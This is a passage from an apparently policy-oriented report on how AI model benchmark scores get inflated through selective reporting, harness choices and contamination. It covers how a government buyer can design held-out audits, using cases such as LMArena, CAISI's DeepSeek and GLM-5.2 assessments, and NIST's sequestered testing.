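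Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' scores, so they could not tell whether 1417 was the best of Meta's results. To test whether selection could matter, they submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose between the copies can publish the one that scored higher by chance. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if they are the usual 95% margins. By the formula above, the higher-scoring of two such copies would score about 6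 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 21 points too high.

The two sides disagree widely about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues summarize their simulation as showing a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but the body of their paper gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It objects that the researchers chose the spread between their simulated versions arbitrarily, which seems fair. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would need a standard deviation of 65, about six times what the identical copies suggest. Chance alone could not produce that much variation, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked each version.

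LMArena welcomes private testing if it helps developers find their best models, but the Llama 4 case shows that voters may favour a model for its chatty style. That style is little use to a ministry that wants correct answers about benefit rules.

LMArena also argues that luck affects a model's score less as new people vote on the released model. This is a good defence of the Arena, where voting continues, but not of a fixed benchmark, because a vendor has no reason to repeat a test on which it was lucky.

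Private testing can also help a developer tune a model, since each version on the site collects more of voters' requests. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed tasks and a language model as judge, so the result does not show how far a model would rise in the Arena itself.

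Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena. LMArena was defending its own ranking. It says it helped Cohere with nine pre-release tests in early 2025, more than it ran for OpenAI or xAI.

### What the Arena changed

The researchers had called private testing an unstated policy. LMArena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the Arena, did publish a policy that month that covered unreleased models. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow developers to test several versions, which suggests that the old one was unclear about this.

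Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena labels scores based on pre-release votes "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. To get a score for a model available early on the Arena, a developer must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, which directly addresses the Llama 4 problem. If the two models differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

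Developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result permanently and to limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Arena has done neither, and private tests are common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside 400 public models. The operator also has more money at stake than before, since its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. A buyer who relies on an Arena score should therefore check that it is no longer preliminary and that it belongs to the version on offer.

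### DeepSeek's benchmarks and CAISI's

A vendor with only one version can still choose which benchmark results to publish. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and compared its results with those in DeepSeek's technical report. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's suite, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had fixed its suite in advance, so it could not drop benchmarks after seeing the results.

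Some of CAISI's own scores show where the gap arose:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (expert science problems) | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks (visual puzzles) | 63% | 46% |

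DeepSeek's model matched or beat Claude on most of the science and mathematics tests. It fell well behind on the last two benchmarks in the table and on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. DeepSeek's report had featured none of these three, so a buyer with only that report would have had no sign of the weakness.

Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that DeepSeek hid anything. DeepSeek could not have run PortBench by itself, and the ARC Prize Foundation restricts access to the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. A developer that reported only the customary public benchmarks, without meaning to conceal anything, could end up with the same flattering results. So could a developer whose model had memorised public questions or been narrowly tuned for them. Showing deliberate selection would require evidence that DeepSeek ran other benchmarks,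 saw poor results and left them out.

A mistake in CAISI's setup is a less likely explanation, because CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond. However, it limited how much text agents could process on each task, and it warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

The eight-month figure also depends on choices made by CAISI, a US government body assessing a Chinese rival to American models. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, two of which, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one benchmark each. Those two benchmarks, on which DeepSeek did badly, therefore supplied two-fifths of the weight, while three mathematics benchmarks on which it did well shared one-fifth. Fixing a suite in advance prevents an evaluator from picking favourable results, but does not make the suite right for every buyer.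 A ministry that needs help with mathematics might reasonably prefer DeepSeek's model, particularly given its price. It was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks for which CAISI compared costs.

Sometimes a developer influences the benchmark itself. The South Korean contest's matched benchmarks may have allowed this, if teams could choose their own targets. Branford and Kraft describe a clearer conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and the two organisations kept their partnership secret until OpenAI used the benchmark to promote its o3 model.

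### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with a special test setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

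The difference lies in the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize's September report on the previous model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, explains the two harnesses. The standard one gives every developer's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The adapted one uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and to condense long histories. With the most reasoning allowed, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, for $26,098. Its best result on the adapted harness was 99.9%, for $18,817.

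ARC Prize published results for six levels of reasoning effort on each harness. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. Picking the best of the six adapted runs could have added at most 3.2 points, whereas switching to the adapted harness raised the best score by 37 points. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9%.

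OpenAI has a reasonable case for its setup. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that agents do best when they remember what they have done, and OpenAI's customers can use both settings. A ministry that will use the model with those settings on should care more about the adapted score. If it plans instead to run several vendors' models through a common platform, it may lose the settings and should look at the standard score. The standard harness is also the better guide for comparing vendors' models under the same conditions. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

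Comparing scores from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate progress. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard harness with GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the adapted one would suggest a gain of 37 points in two months. The gain was 7.6 points when both models used the standard harness, and 0.1 points when both used the adapted one, because there was almost no room left to improve.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the harness. Willison lists a GPT-6 Astra launch score of 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of analysing compiled software. If the four attempts at each task were independent, the average single-attempt success rate could be anything from 70% to 99%. The lower figure applies if all the tasks were equally hard, because a model that fails 30% of the time fails four times in a row on only about 0.8% of tasks. A four-attempt score is useful if the buyer can easily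 recognise a correct answer, but a staff member who asks about a benefit rule once and cannot tell whether the reply is right needs the single-attempt score.

A model's apparent lead also depends on which rivals it is compared with. When OpenAI announced its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's competing Claude Fable 5 had no published result on that benchmark. The way a benchmark's questions are chosen can also bias a comparison. Wohnig and colleagues point out that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, kept only questions that five particular models had failed. Those five start at a disadvantage, so a new model can beat them without being more capable.

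### What to ask bidders for

A buyer can uncover much selective reporting by asking for the missing results. Vendors are likely to answer open questions with marketing, as they did on the GovAI Coalition's form, so the buyer should request figures and a signed statement that they are complete. A large developer may run far more internal tests than anyone could read, so it would be sensible to limit the request to the benchmarks named in the tender and the 12 months before the bid.

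The buyer usually can't verify that nothing is missing, but even a partial answer helps. If a bidder admits to testing ten similar versions on a 400-question benchmark, the buyer knows that a 3-point lead could be luck. The request should cover:

- every version of the model that the bidder tested on the named benchmarks, with all the scores, and written confirmation of which version it will deliver
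- every benchmark it ran on that version, published or not, and any money or other help it gave to the benchmarks' makers
- the settings for each run, including the prompts, tools, harness, reasoning effort and limits on time or text
- the number of attempts at each task, how the bidder chose or combined the answers, and how many times it repeated the whole test
- the cost of each run and the average cost per task, at the prices the buyer would pay
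- the exact version and settings of every rival model in a comparison, and who ran the tests

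## Building a held-out audit

Even a bidder's complete answers describe tests that the bidder ran itself. To find out how much of a public score reflects ability, the buyer needs a held-out set of test tasks that the developer has not seen and cannot train on. An auditor tests the model on both the public benchmark and the held-out set, then compares the scores. Designing the held-out set takes most of the work, because a bad design can show a gap where there is no inflation or miss inflation that exists.

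### Defining the ability

The auditor should first write down what the buyer wants to know, without looking at the benchmark. The invented ministry wants to know how often a system will correctly answer staff questions about benefit rules. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method published in August, also has organisations build their tests around their own objectives.

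*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes experts getting this step wrong. Shortly after the United States passed the No Child Left Behind Act, which attached consequences to state test scores, a panel considered how to use NAEP to check those scores. It concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because differences in format and difficulty might explain any gap between the two. Koretz and Béguin reply that people rarely want to know how pupils do on one particular format, so if gains shrink when the format changes, the state scores were misleading.

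A vendor whose model does badly on an audit may also blame the format of the audit's questions. The ministry should accept this explanation only if its staff will ask the system questions in the benchmark's format.

### Writing the specification

A specification sets out how many tasks the audit will have on each topic, their format and difficulty, and how the auditor will mark them. To write one, the auditor has to compare what the public benchmark rewards with what the buyer needs.

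Koretz and Béguin do this with two sets of weights. They treat a score, ζ, as depending on many elements of performance, π₁, π₂ and so on. An element's test weight is the amount by which the score rises when performance on that element improves slightly:

λᵢ = ∂ζ / ∂πᵢ

The test weight of an element of performance is how much it affects the benchmark score, and its inference weight is its importance to the conclusion the buyer wants to draw. Nobody can state inference weights exactly, but large mismatches between the two are easy to recognise. Skill at choosing between lettered options, for example, may have a high test weight and an inference weight of zero. Many other elements matter to the buyer but never appear in the test.

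On a benchmark that counts correct answers, each topic affects the score in proportion to its share of the questions. Suppose 60% of the public questions are about who is eligible for a benefit, but only 30% of the questions staff ask are. If a vendor raises only its accuracy on eligibility, by 10 percentage points, its public score rises by 6 points while its accuracy on the ministry's work rises by 3. Half the public gain is inflation, even though the model has improved at eligibility questions. A held-out set with the benchmark's mix of topics would not reveal this inflation, because it would show the same 6-point gain. The ministry should therefore use the mix in its own work, or at least report each topic separately.

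The auditor also needs to know which features of the benchmark a vendor could prepare for. Koretz and Béguin recommend comparing several versions of a test to find features that recur, and reading test-preparation books to see which of these teachers already exploit. The closest AI equivalent of those books is probably the advertising of training-data firms such as AfterQuery. The benchmark's omissions are harder to spot than its recurring features, but a list of questions that staff asked over the past year would help.

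### Five kinds of audit

| Kind | Main cost | What it can detect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel form | Writing new tasks and matching their difficulty | Memorised questions and answers | Misses tuning to the benchmark's format; a harder set looks like inflation |
| Private set kept by a third party | A fee, or a share of the upkeep | Memorised answers; differences between vendors on the same unseen tasks | Tasks leak; the keeper may have a conflict of interest; the tasks may not suit the buyer |
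| Audit questions inside the main test | A modest number of extra tasks, and control of the main test | Tuning to particular topics or formats | Too few questions to detect small effects; vendors learn to predict them |
| Sequestered testing | Secure computers and staff to run them | Memorised answers and reliance on online look-ups | Vendors refuse to hand over the model, or submit one they do not sell |
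| Samples of the buyer's own work | Staff time to select, anonymise and mark cases | Poor performance on the job itself | A low score may mean harder work, not an inflated benchmark |

A buyer can combine these methods. For example, the ministry could write a parallel form and pay an outside body to keep it and run it on sealed computers.

The parallel form gives the cleanest measure of memorisation because only the particular questions change, but the new questions must be as difficult as the old ones. Most of the drop in scores on the new ImageNet photographs came from a mismatch in difficulty. To check for this, the ministry could ask a few officials who have seen neither set to answer a random selection from both. If they find the new questions harder, the auditor should correct for that before accusing a vendor.

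Samples of real work are the best guide to whether a system will be useful, but they can't show by themselves why it falls short. If a model scores 84% on the benchmark and 65% on last month's staff questions, its benchmark score may be inflated, or staff may ask harder questions. In either case, the ministry should not buy the system for unsupervised use. Past cases also contain personal details. The official who handled a case may have got it wrong, so two people should check each answer independently.

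Half the ministry's held-out tasks could copy the benchmark's style, and the rest could be requests in officials' own words. The second half is needed because new tasks in the benchmark's style can fail to reveal that a model was tuned narrowly to that style.

### Audit questions inside the main test

Koretz and Béguin proposed putting the audit inside the high-stakes test, an arrangement they called a self-monitoring assessment. They were unhappy with separate audit tests such as NAEP, which covers only three grades and is not given every year. Differences in scale, pupils or effort can also distort comparisons between the two tests. If the audit questions are mixed in with the ordinary ones, the same pupils answer both on the same day and have the same reason to try.

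Content audit questions cover important material that the ordinary questions leave out, while style audit questions cover the usual material in an unusual form. Koretz and Béguin cite research on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, in which people found near-copies of a mathematics question easier than questions with the same mathematics in a different style. If pupils do much better on the ordinary questions than on the audit questions, or if the gap grows over the years, the scores may be inflated.

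The timing matters because test-makers compare one year with the next by repeating some questions, called linking items, and taking better results on them as a sign that pupils have improved. If teachers have coached pupils on questions of that type, the test-maker counts the coaching as learning. Any audit question added later then looks harder than it is, and the audit misses part of the inflation.

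Koretz and Béguin's simplest design includes the audit questions from the first year, before anyone has had time to coach. This puts the audit and regular questions on a sound common scale, but the designers have to guess what teachers will exploit, and teachers can study the audit questions too. In a variation, the designers prepare several blocks of audit questions at the start and use a different block each year. Adding the questions after a few years instead lets the designers target known coaching methods, but makes it harder to put both kinds of question on a common scale. A late audit probably understates total inflation, but it can still show which schools have more inflation than others. Test-makers with enough room in the test could include audit questions both at the start and later.

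In the last design, pupils elsewhere who do not face the high-stakes test answer both the ordinary and the audit questions to establish how hard each question is. This solves the scaling problem, but it is expensive, relies on schools that gain nothing from helping, and assumes that their pupils have followed a similar curriculum. The idea transfers well to AI because older models that nobody could have tuned to the benchmark can replace the outside pupils, so there is no need to recruit schools.

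*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first trials, which used mathematics tests in three grades, including New York's 2011 tests. The trials checked whether embedded audit questions would detect inflation that earlier research had documented. In many of the trials, the questions did detect it, despite severe biases that made inflation harder to find. The gap in performance between ordinary and audit questions was related to factors that earlier studies had linked to test preparation, such as school poverty and whether a pupil had scored just below "Proficient" the year before.

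But several comparisons found no inflation in a state where it was known to exist, so an auditor should hesitate to clear a model just because a handful of embedded questions showed no gap. The auditor can also test the audit first by deliberately training a copy of an open-weight model on the public benchmark, or on thousands of similar questions, and checking whether the audit detects the inflation. If it doesn't, it is unlikely to detect inflation in a vendor's model.

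Embedding also helps with AI because a vendor that runs its model as an online service might give more computing power to an audit it knew about. If the ministry mixes public and held-out tasks at random, the vendor will find it harder to treat them differently. However, the ministry has to run the whole test itself, since it cannot add questions to a benchmark that the vendor runs.

### NIST's sealed tests

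In sequestered testing, the evaluator runs the developer's model on tasks kept hidden from the developer. NIST describes how this works in TrojAI, its programme for detecting hidden malicious behaviour in AI models. A developer submits a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. NIST copies the container to a machine with no network connection, so the program cannot look anything up online or send the test items back to the developer. NIST then gives the program the hidden items one at a time, stops when the items or the permitted time run out, and posts the score.

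In July 2026 NIST launched a broader programme of sequestered tests, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), with the evaluation period due to begin in August. Participation is voluntary (Defense One, 2026). According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, organisations can take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider supplies an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it. A model provider submits a model, which NIST runs on the hidden data. NIST publishes the results of every submitted system under the name of the organisation that sent it.

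AITE began with three tests, all of which involve interpreting images:

| Test | What the model does | Trials | Error measure | First result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Judges whether a measurement shows two dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome | Judges whether software has correctly identified a set of genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
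| Public safety | Decides whether three video frames show an emergency or similar event | 3,000 | Detection cost, a weighted mix of misses and false alarms | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the first results, all from one system identified only as "Example Model 1". They show how badly a model can do on unfamiliar specialist work. If the genome measure is the plain average of two error rates, as its name suggests, tossing a coin would score 0.5, and this model did slightly worse. The results can't measure score inflation because there is no public version of these tests to compare them with.

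A ministry could not yet rely on NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) for a purchase. A vendor that expects a poor result can stay away. NIST publishes every submission, so a vendor that takes part cannot hide a bad result, a safeguard most leaderboards lack. The tests are also far from office work, although NIST plans to add language tasks. NIST's question-and-answer page of the same name warns people not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and says that results are not endorsements.

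The more promising role for a ministry is as a data provider. It would supply its own confidential questions and get measurements of several leading models without building a laboratory. NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for sensitive material that is not secret. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests, but it will accept very few new ones in the current phase and will choose them partly for how easy they are to add (NIST road map, 2026).

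### How many tasks the audit needs

With too few tasks, chance can hide a real gap. The usual calculation starts from two choices. The auditor decides how often to accept a false alarm when there is no real gap, typically 5% of the time, and how often to catch a real gap of a given size, typically 80%. For two separate sets of *n* independent tasks each,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the expected share of correct answers and *d* is the gap the auditor wants to detect, also as a share. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. With scores near 75%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.1875, which gives:

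| Gap to detect | Tasks in each set |
|---|---|
| 15 points | about 130 |
| 10 points | about 295 |
| 5 points | about 1,180 |
| 3 points | about 3,270 |
| 2 points | about 7,360 |

The 1,205 new problems in the GSM1k study were about enough to detect a 5-point gap. If a specialist needs an hour to write a task and a colleague needs half an hour to check it, 1,180 tasks would take 1,770 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Writing and checking 295 tasks would take about 11 weeks.

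The size of the public benchmark also limits the audit. If the benchmark has only 500 tasks, chance error in its scores prevents the audit from detecting a 5-point gap with 80% reliability, no matter how many held-out tasks are used. The smallest detectable gap would be about 7.7 points with 500 held-out tasks, 6.6 with 1,000, and 5.4 with an unlimited number. A ministry that faces two bidders 3 points apart on a 500-question benchmark should probably spend its money on a longer held-out test and rank the bidders on that, rather than try to measure how inflated each score is.

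Pairing can reduce the number of tasks an audit needs. Koretz and Béguin suggest matching each audit question to the ordinary question whose weakness it is meant to expose. If a model's results on the two halves of a pair have a correlation *r*, the auditor needs only (1 − *r*) times as many tasks as without pairing. With a correlation of 0.4, the auditor could detect a 5-point gap using about 710 pairs.

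Related tasks have the opposite effect. If five questions all concern the same document, a model that misreads the document may get all five wrong, so they provide less information than five unrelated questions. With *m* questions per document and a correlation of ρ between their results, the auditor needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many tasks. Five questions per document and a correlation of 0.2 would raise the requirement from 1,180 tasks to about 2,120. Running the same tasks many times averages out the variation in the model's answers, but not the chance variation in which tasks the auditor wrote.

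The type of task can also greatly affect precision. AITE's public safety test has 3,000 trials, yet the top of its interval is more than three times the bottom. Ordinary accuracy on 3,000 questions would have a margin of under 2 percentage points. When a measure depends heavily on a few kinds of mistake, the auditor needs a small pilot to estimate the measure's variability before fixing the number of tasks.

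### How held-out tasks wear out

A held-out set loses value as more people and machines see it. Staff can leak it, but a more routine danger is running the test. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that anyone testing a model through its developer's online service has to send the developer every question in full. The developer may log the questions, and the log may end up in training data.

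The first run on a vendor's service is therefore the most trustworthy. According to Truong and colleagues, Scale AI applies this idea to its private SEAL leaderboard by blocking models that may already have seen the prompts. A buyer can also require the vendor to delete the logs, but will have trouble checking that the vendor has done so.

Scores leak information even when the tasks stay secret. If a vendor may submit ten similar versions of its model and keep the best score, it can gain up to about 1.9 points by luck on a set of 1,180 tasks, or 3.9 points on a set of 295. A vendor that learns which tasks it failed can raise its score much more. The auditor should allow one run per bidder, announce only the overall score and perhaps broad topic scores, and keep results on individual tasks private until it retires the set.

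Held-out tasks also become too easy. Esposito and Zhang express a task's power to separate models as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the task's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* runs from 0 for a task nobody has seen to 1 for one that developers can fully predict. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. A secret task that every model can do is as useless for ranking as a hard one that every model has memorised. They also assume that the cost of writing tasks rises faster and faster as models improve, because fewer people can write hard enough ones. This is plausible for advanced mathematics. It matters less to a ministry, whose staff will go on asking about benefit rules at much the same level of difficulty, and which may be quite content if every bidder scores 97%.

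None of the research cited here establishes how long a held-out set lasts, so an auditor needs to check for leaks. One way is to write the tasks in blocks and leave at least one unopened, much as in Koretz and Béguin's rotating design. When a new model takes an old block, the auditor also gives it an unopened block of the same difficulty. If the model does clearly better on the old block, that block has probably leaked. With blocks of 295 tasks, the auditor can detect a 10-point difference, but smaller leaks will go unnoticed.

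The auditor should retire a block as soon as it is known to have leaked. If a vendor's service has processed a block, the auditor should not use it to judge that vendor again unless there is good reason to trust that the vendor kept none of it. If the audit is meant to rank bidders, the auditor should also retire tasks that every bidder gets right.

### Whether to trust a private test

Keeping the test secret means that vendors and the public have to take the score on trust. Truong and colleagues identify several reasons why they might doubt it. Outsiders cannot repeat the test or examine the mistakes. A benchmark with a grand name may measure something narrow, such as writing code. And the organisation that runs it may have clients among the companies it tests.

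Truong and colleagues' main example of a conflict of interest is Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also ranks their models. Even if it never sells a test question, the data it sells might resemble the tests it writes, which would favour its customers. Truong and colleagues do not show that this has happened. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a tester's work rather than dismiss it, since Scale AI's researchers also produced GSM1k, one of the more useful audits of public benchmarks.

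They propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including the questions and answers, while publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT admission test already works roughly like this. Its owner keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Esposito and Zhang reach much the same position, and add that the body in charge should be independent and have steady public funding, since a private tester pays the full cost of a good benchmark but captures only part of its value.

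Some researchers reject any secrecy, arguing that hidden tests favour insiders and that the answer to contamination is to keep adding new public tasks. SWE-bench Pro gives this view some support, because OpenAI was able to find the broken tasks by reading them. A private set may have just as many broken tasks, and nobody outside would know. But new public tasks protect a purchase only until developers train on them, which may happen before the contract is signed.

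Truong and colleagues would also hide scoring thresholds and the rule for combining results, because developers can tune to these too. They draw on an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting a worker's tasks. A worker who dislikes risk then spreads effort across all the tasks instead of concentrating on one.

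Hiding the scoring rule seems a mistake in public purchasing. In the dispute with Motif, the South Korean ministry's best defence was that it had published its criteria in advance. A buyer can publish the scoring rule and the full list of topics, keep secret which tasks it will draw from them, and still get most of the benefit of uncertainty. A wide list also makes the specification less useful for narrow tuning.

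Other safeguards cost little. Before bids arrive, the buyer can publish a digital fingerprint of the held-out file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single question. When the buyer releases the file, bidders can confirm that nobody swapped the tasks to suit a favourite. An outside expert can check a random sample of tasks and marks under a confidentiality agreement. Releasing retired blocks would let everyone look for broken questions, but it would also give vendors practice material for the next round. NIST often keeps its face recognition images secret even after a test ends. A ministry that can afford fresh tasks each time should probably release the old ones, because bidders' trust matters more to it than saving questions.

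### Running the two tests

The auditor should rerun the public benchmark instead of using the vendor's published score. Otherwise the gap between the public and held-out scores will also reflect differences between the vendor's setup and the auditor's. Both test sets need the same model version, prompts, tools, reasoning effort, time limit and number of attempts. The auditor should shuffle them together and run them over the same period, in case the vendor updates its service halfway through.

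The auditor should run both sets offline, since only the public answers are on the web. If staff will use the system with search, the auditor should then repeat the held-out set online.

Marking can also create a false gap between public and held-out scores. If a language model marks the answers, it may have seen the public questions in training and judge answers to them more accurately. Officials should check a random sample of answers from both sets without knowing which set or vendor each came from. The auditor should also decide before the test how to count refusals, crashes and late answers, since it will be tempting to settle these in someone's favour afterwards.

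### Is the tested version the one on sale?

NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test is probably the best-known sealed test that buyers use. Truong and colleagues describe it as the gold standard in its field. Any vendor can submit an algorithm, and NIST runs them all on the same hidden images in the same environment. NIST reports how often each algorithm wrongly matches images of two different people or fails to match images of the same person, and has examined how errors differ between demographic groups. Government agencies use the results widely.

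Even a careful NIST measurement applies only to the algorithm that the vendor submitted. A vendor could submit its most accurate algorithm and sell a faster or cheaper one, or sell the same algorithm with different settings. The tested version of Llama 4 Maverick, for example, was very different from the released one. A police force might also use the algorithm with poor cameras. Sealing the test data prevents tuning to the images, but it doesn't show whether the product contains the algorithm that was tested.

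Language models make the problem harder because a vendor can change an online service without changing its name. If the vendor delivers the model as files, the auditor can compare a digital fingerprint of those files with one taken when the model was tested. With an online service, the buyer has to test again after delivery and needs a contract that allows retesting.

An unopened block gives the most trustworthy retest, but detecting a 5-point drop would again take about 1,180 tasks in each set. Repeating the original tasks would take only about 350 if results on the same task have a correlation of 0.7 between the two runs. However, the vendor may have logged those tasks the first time, and a worse model that has learned the answers could pass. The ministry could repeat a few hundred old tasks every month as a routine check and save an unopened block for when staff complain that the system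 has got worse.

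## Estimating inflation from audit results

A model may score lower on an audit than on the public benchmark because its public score is inflated, or because the audit is harder. Human judgements of difficulty don't fully show which explanation is right. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its guide to evaluation statistics, estimated how hard each GPQA-Diamond question was for 22 language models. These estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. The labels may be wrong, or people and models may find different questions hard. In either case, an auditor also needs other models' scores on both tests.

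### Comparing with a reference model

A reference model takes the public benchmark and the audit under the same conditions as the bidder's model. If the audit is harder, the reference model should lose points too. The basic estimate is

relative inflation = (model's public score − reference's public score) − (model's audit score − reference's audit score)

Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. In the invented ministry's case, Vendor A scored 84% on the public benchmark and 70% on fresh tasks, a drop of 14 points. Vendor B scored 79% and 77%, a drop of 2. With B as the reference, the estimate for A is 14 − 2, or 12 points. If the fresh tasks had been 10 points harder for both vendors, both drops would have been 10 points larger, but the estimate would still have been 12.

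The calculation works because the difference in ability cancels out. If the two tests measure the same ability and neither vendor could prepare for the audit, then, leaving chance aside,

(q_A + b_A − q_B − b_B) − (q_A − q_B) = b_A − b_B

The estimate is the difference between the two vendors' biases on the public benchmark. If both scores are 14 points too high, the estimate is zero, so it cannot show inflation that the vendors share. The estimate also describes bias at a single date, so it measures inflation, which is growth in bias, only if the two scores were equally biased to begin with.

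### GLM-5.2 on two programming tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the figures for a real example. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026 and placed its coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI ran it on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified and the non-public benchmark PortBench. Each PortBench task asks an agent to rewrite a working command-line tool (a program operated by typing commands) in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes.

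| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 26.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 3.0 |

Figures after ± are standard errors. GLM-5.2's score fell by 33.6 points on PortBench, but Opus 4.8's also fell, by 26.4 points, and counting the whole of GLM-5.2's drop as inflation would mean counting the whole of Opus 4.8's as inflation too.

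With Opus 4.8 as the reference, GLM-5.2 was 11.8 points behind on the public test and 19.0 behind on PortBench. Its deficit grew by 7.2 points, which is the estimate of relative inflation. All four scores contribute chance error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the estimate is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2.0² + 1.5² + 4.5² + 4.0²) ≈ 6.5

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −6 to 20 points, so the results are compatible with either no inflation or a lot of it.

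Comparing GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 gives a very different estimate. GLM-5.2 was 5.7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36.3 behind on PortBench. The estimate is the difference, 30.6 points, with a standard error of about 5.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller. All the models did the same tasks, and an unusually hard selection would lower every score, so part of the error cancels when the auditor subtracts one model's score from another's. If two models' chance errors on each test had a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors would be about 4.6 points for the Opus comparison and 4.4 for the GPT comparison, and neither conclusion would change. An auditor who has the results for every task can calculate the error directly instead of assuming a correlation.

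### Percentage points and log-odds

Comparing scores in percentage points can mislead when one test is much harder than the other. Two models that score 87% and 75% on an easy test may be further apart on a hard one simply because both scores are closer to the middle of the scale, where a given difference in ability changes the score more.

Log-odds reduce this problem. The odds of success are the share of successes divided by the share of failures, so a score of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

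log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.1, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

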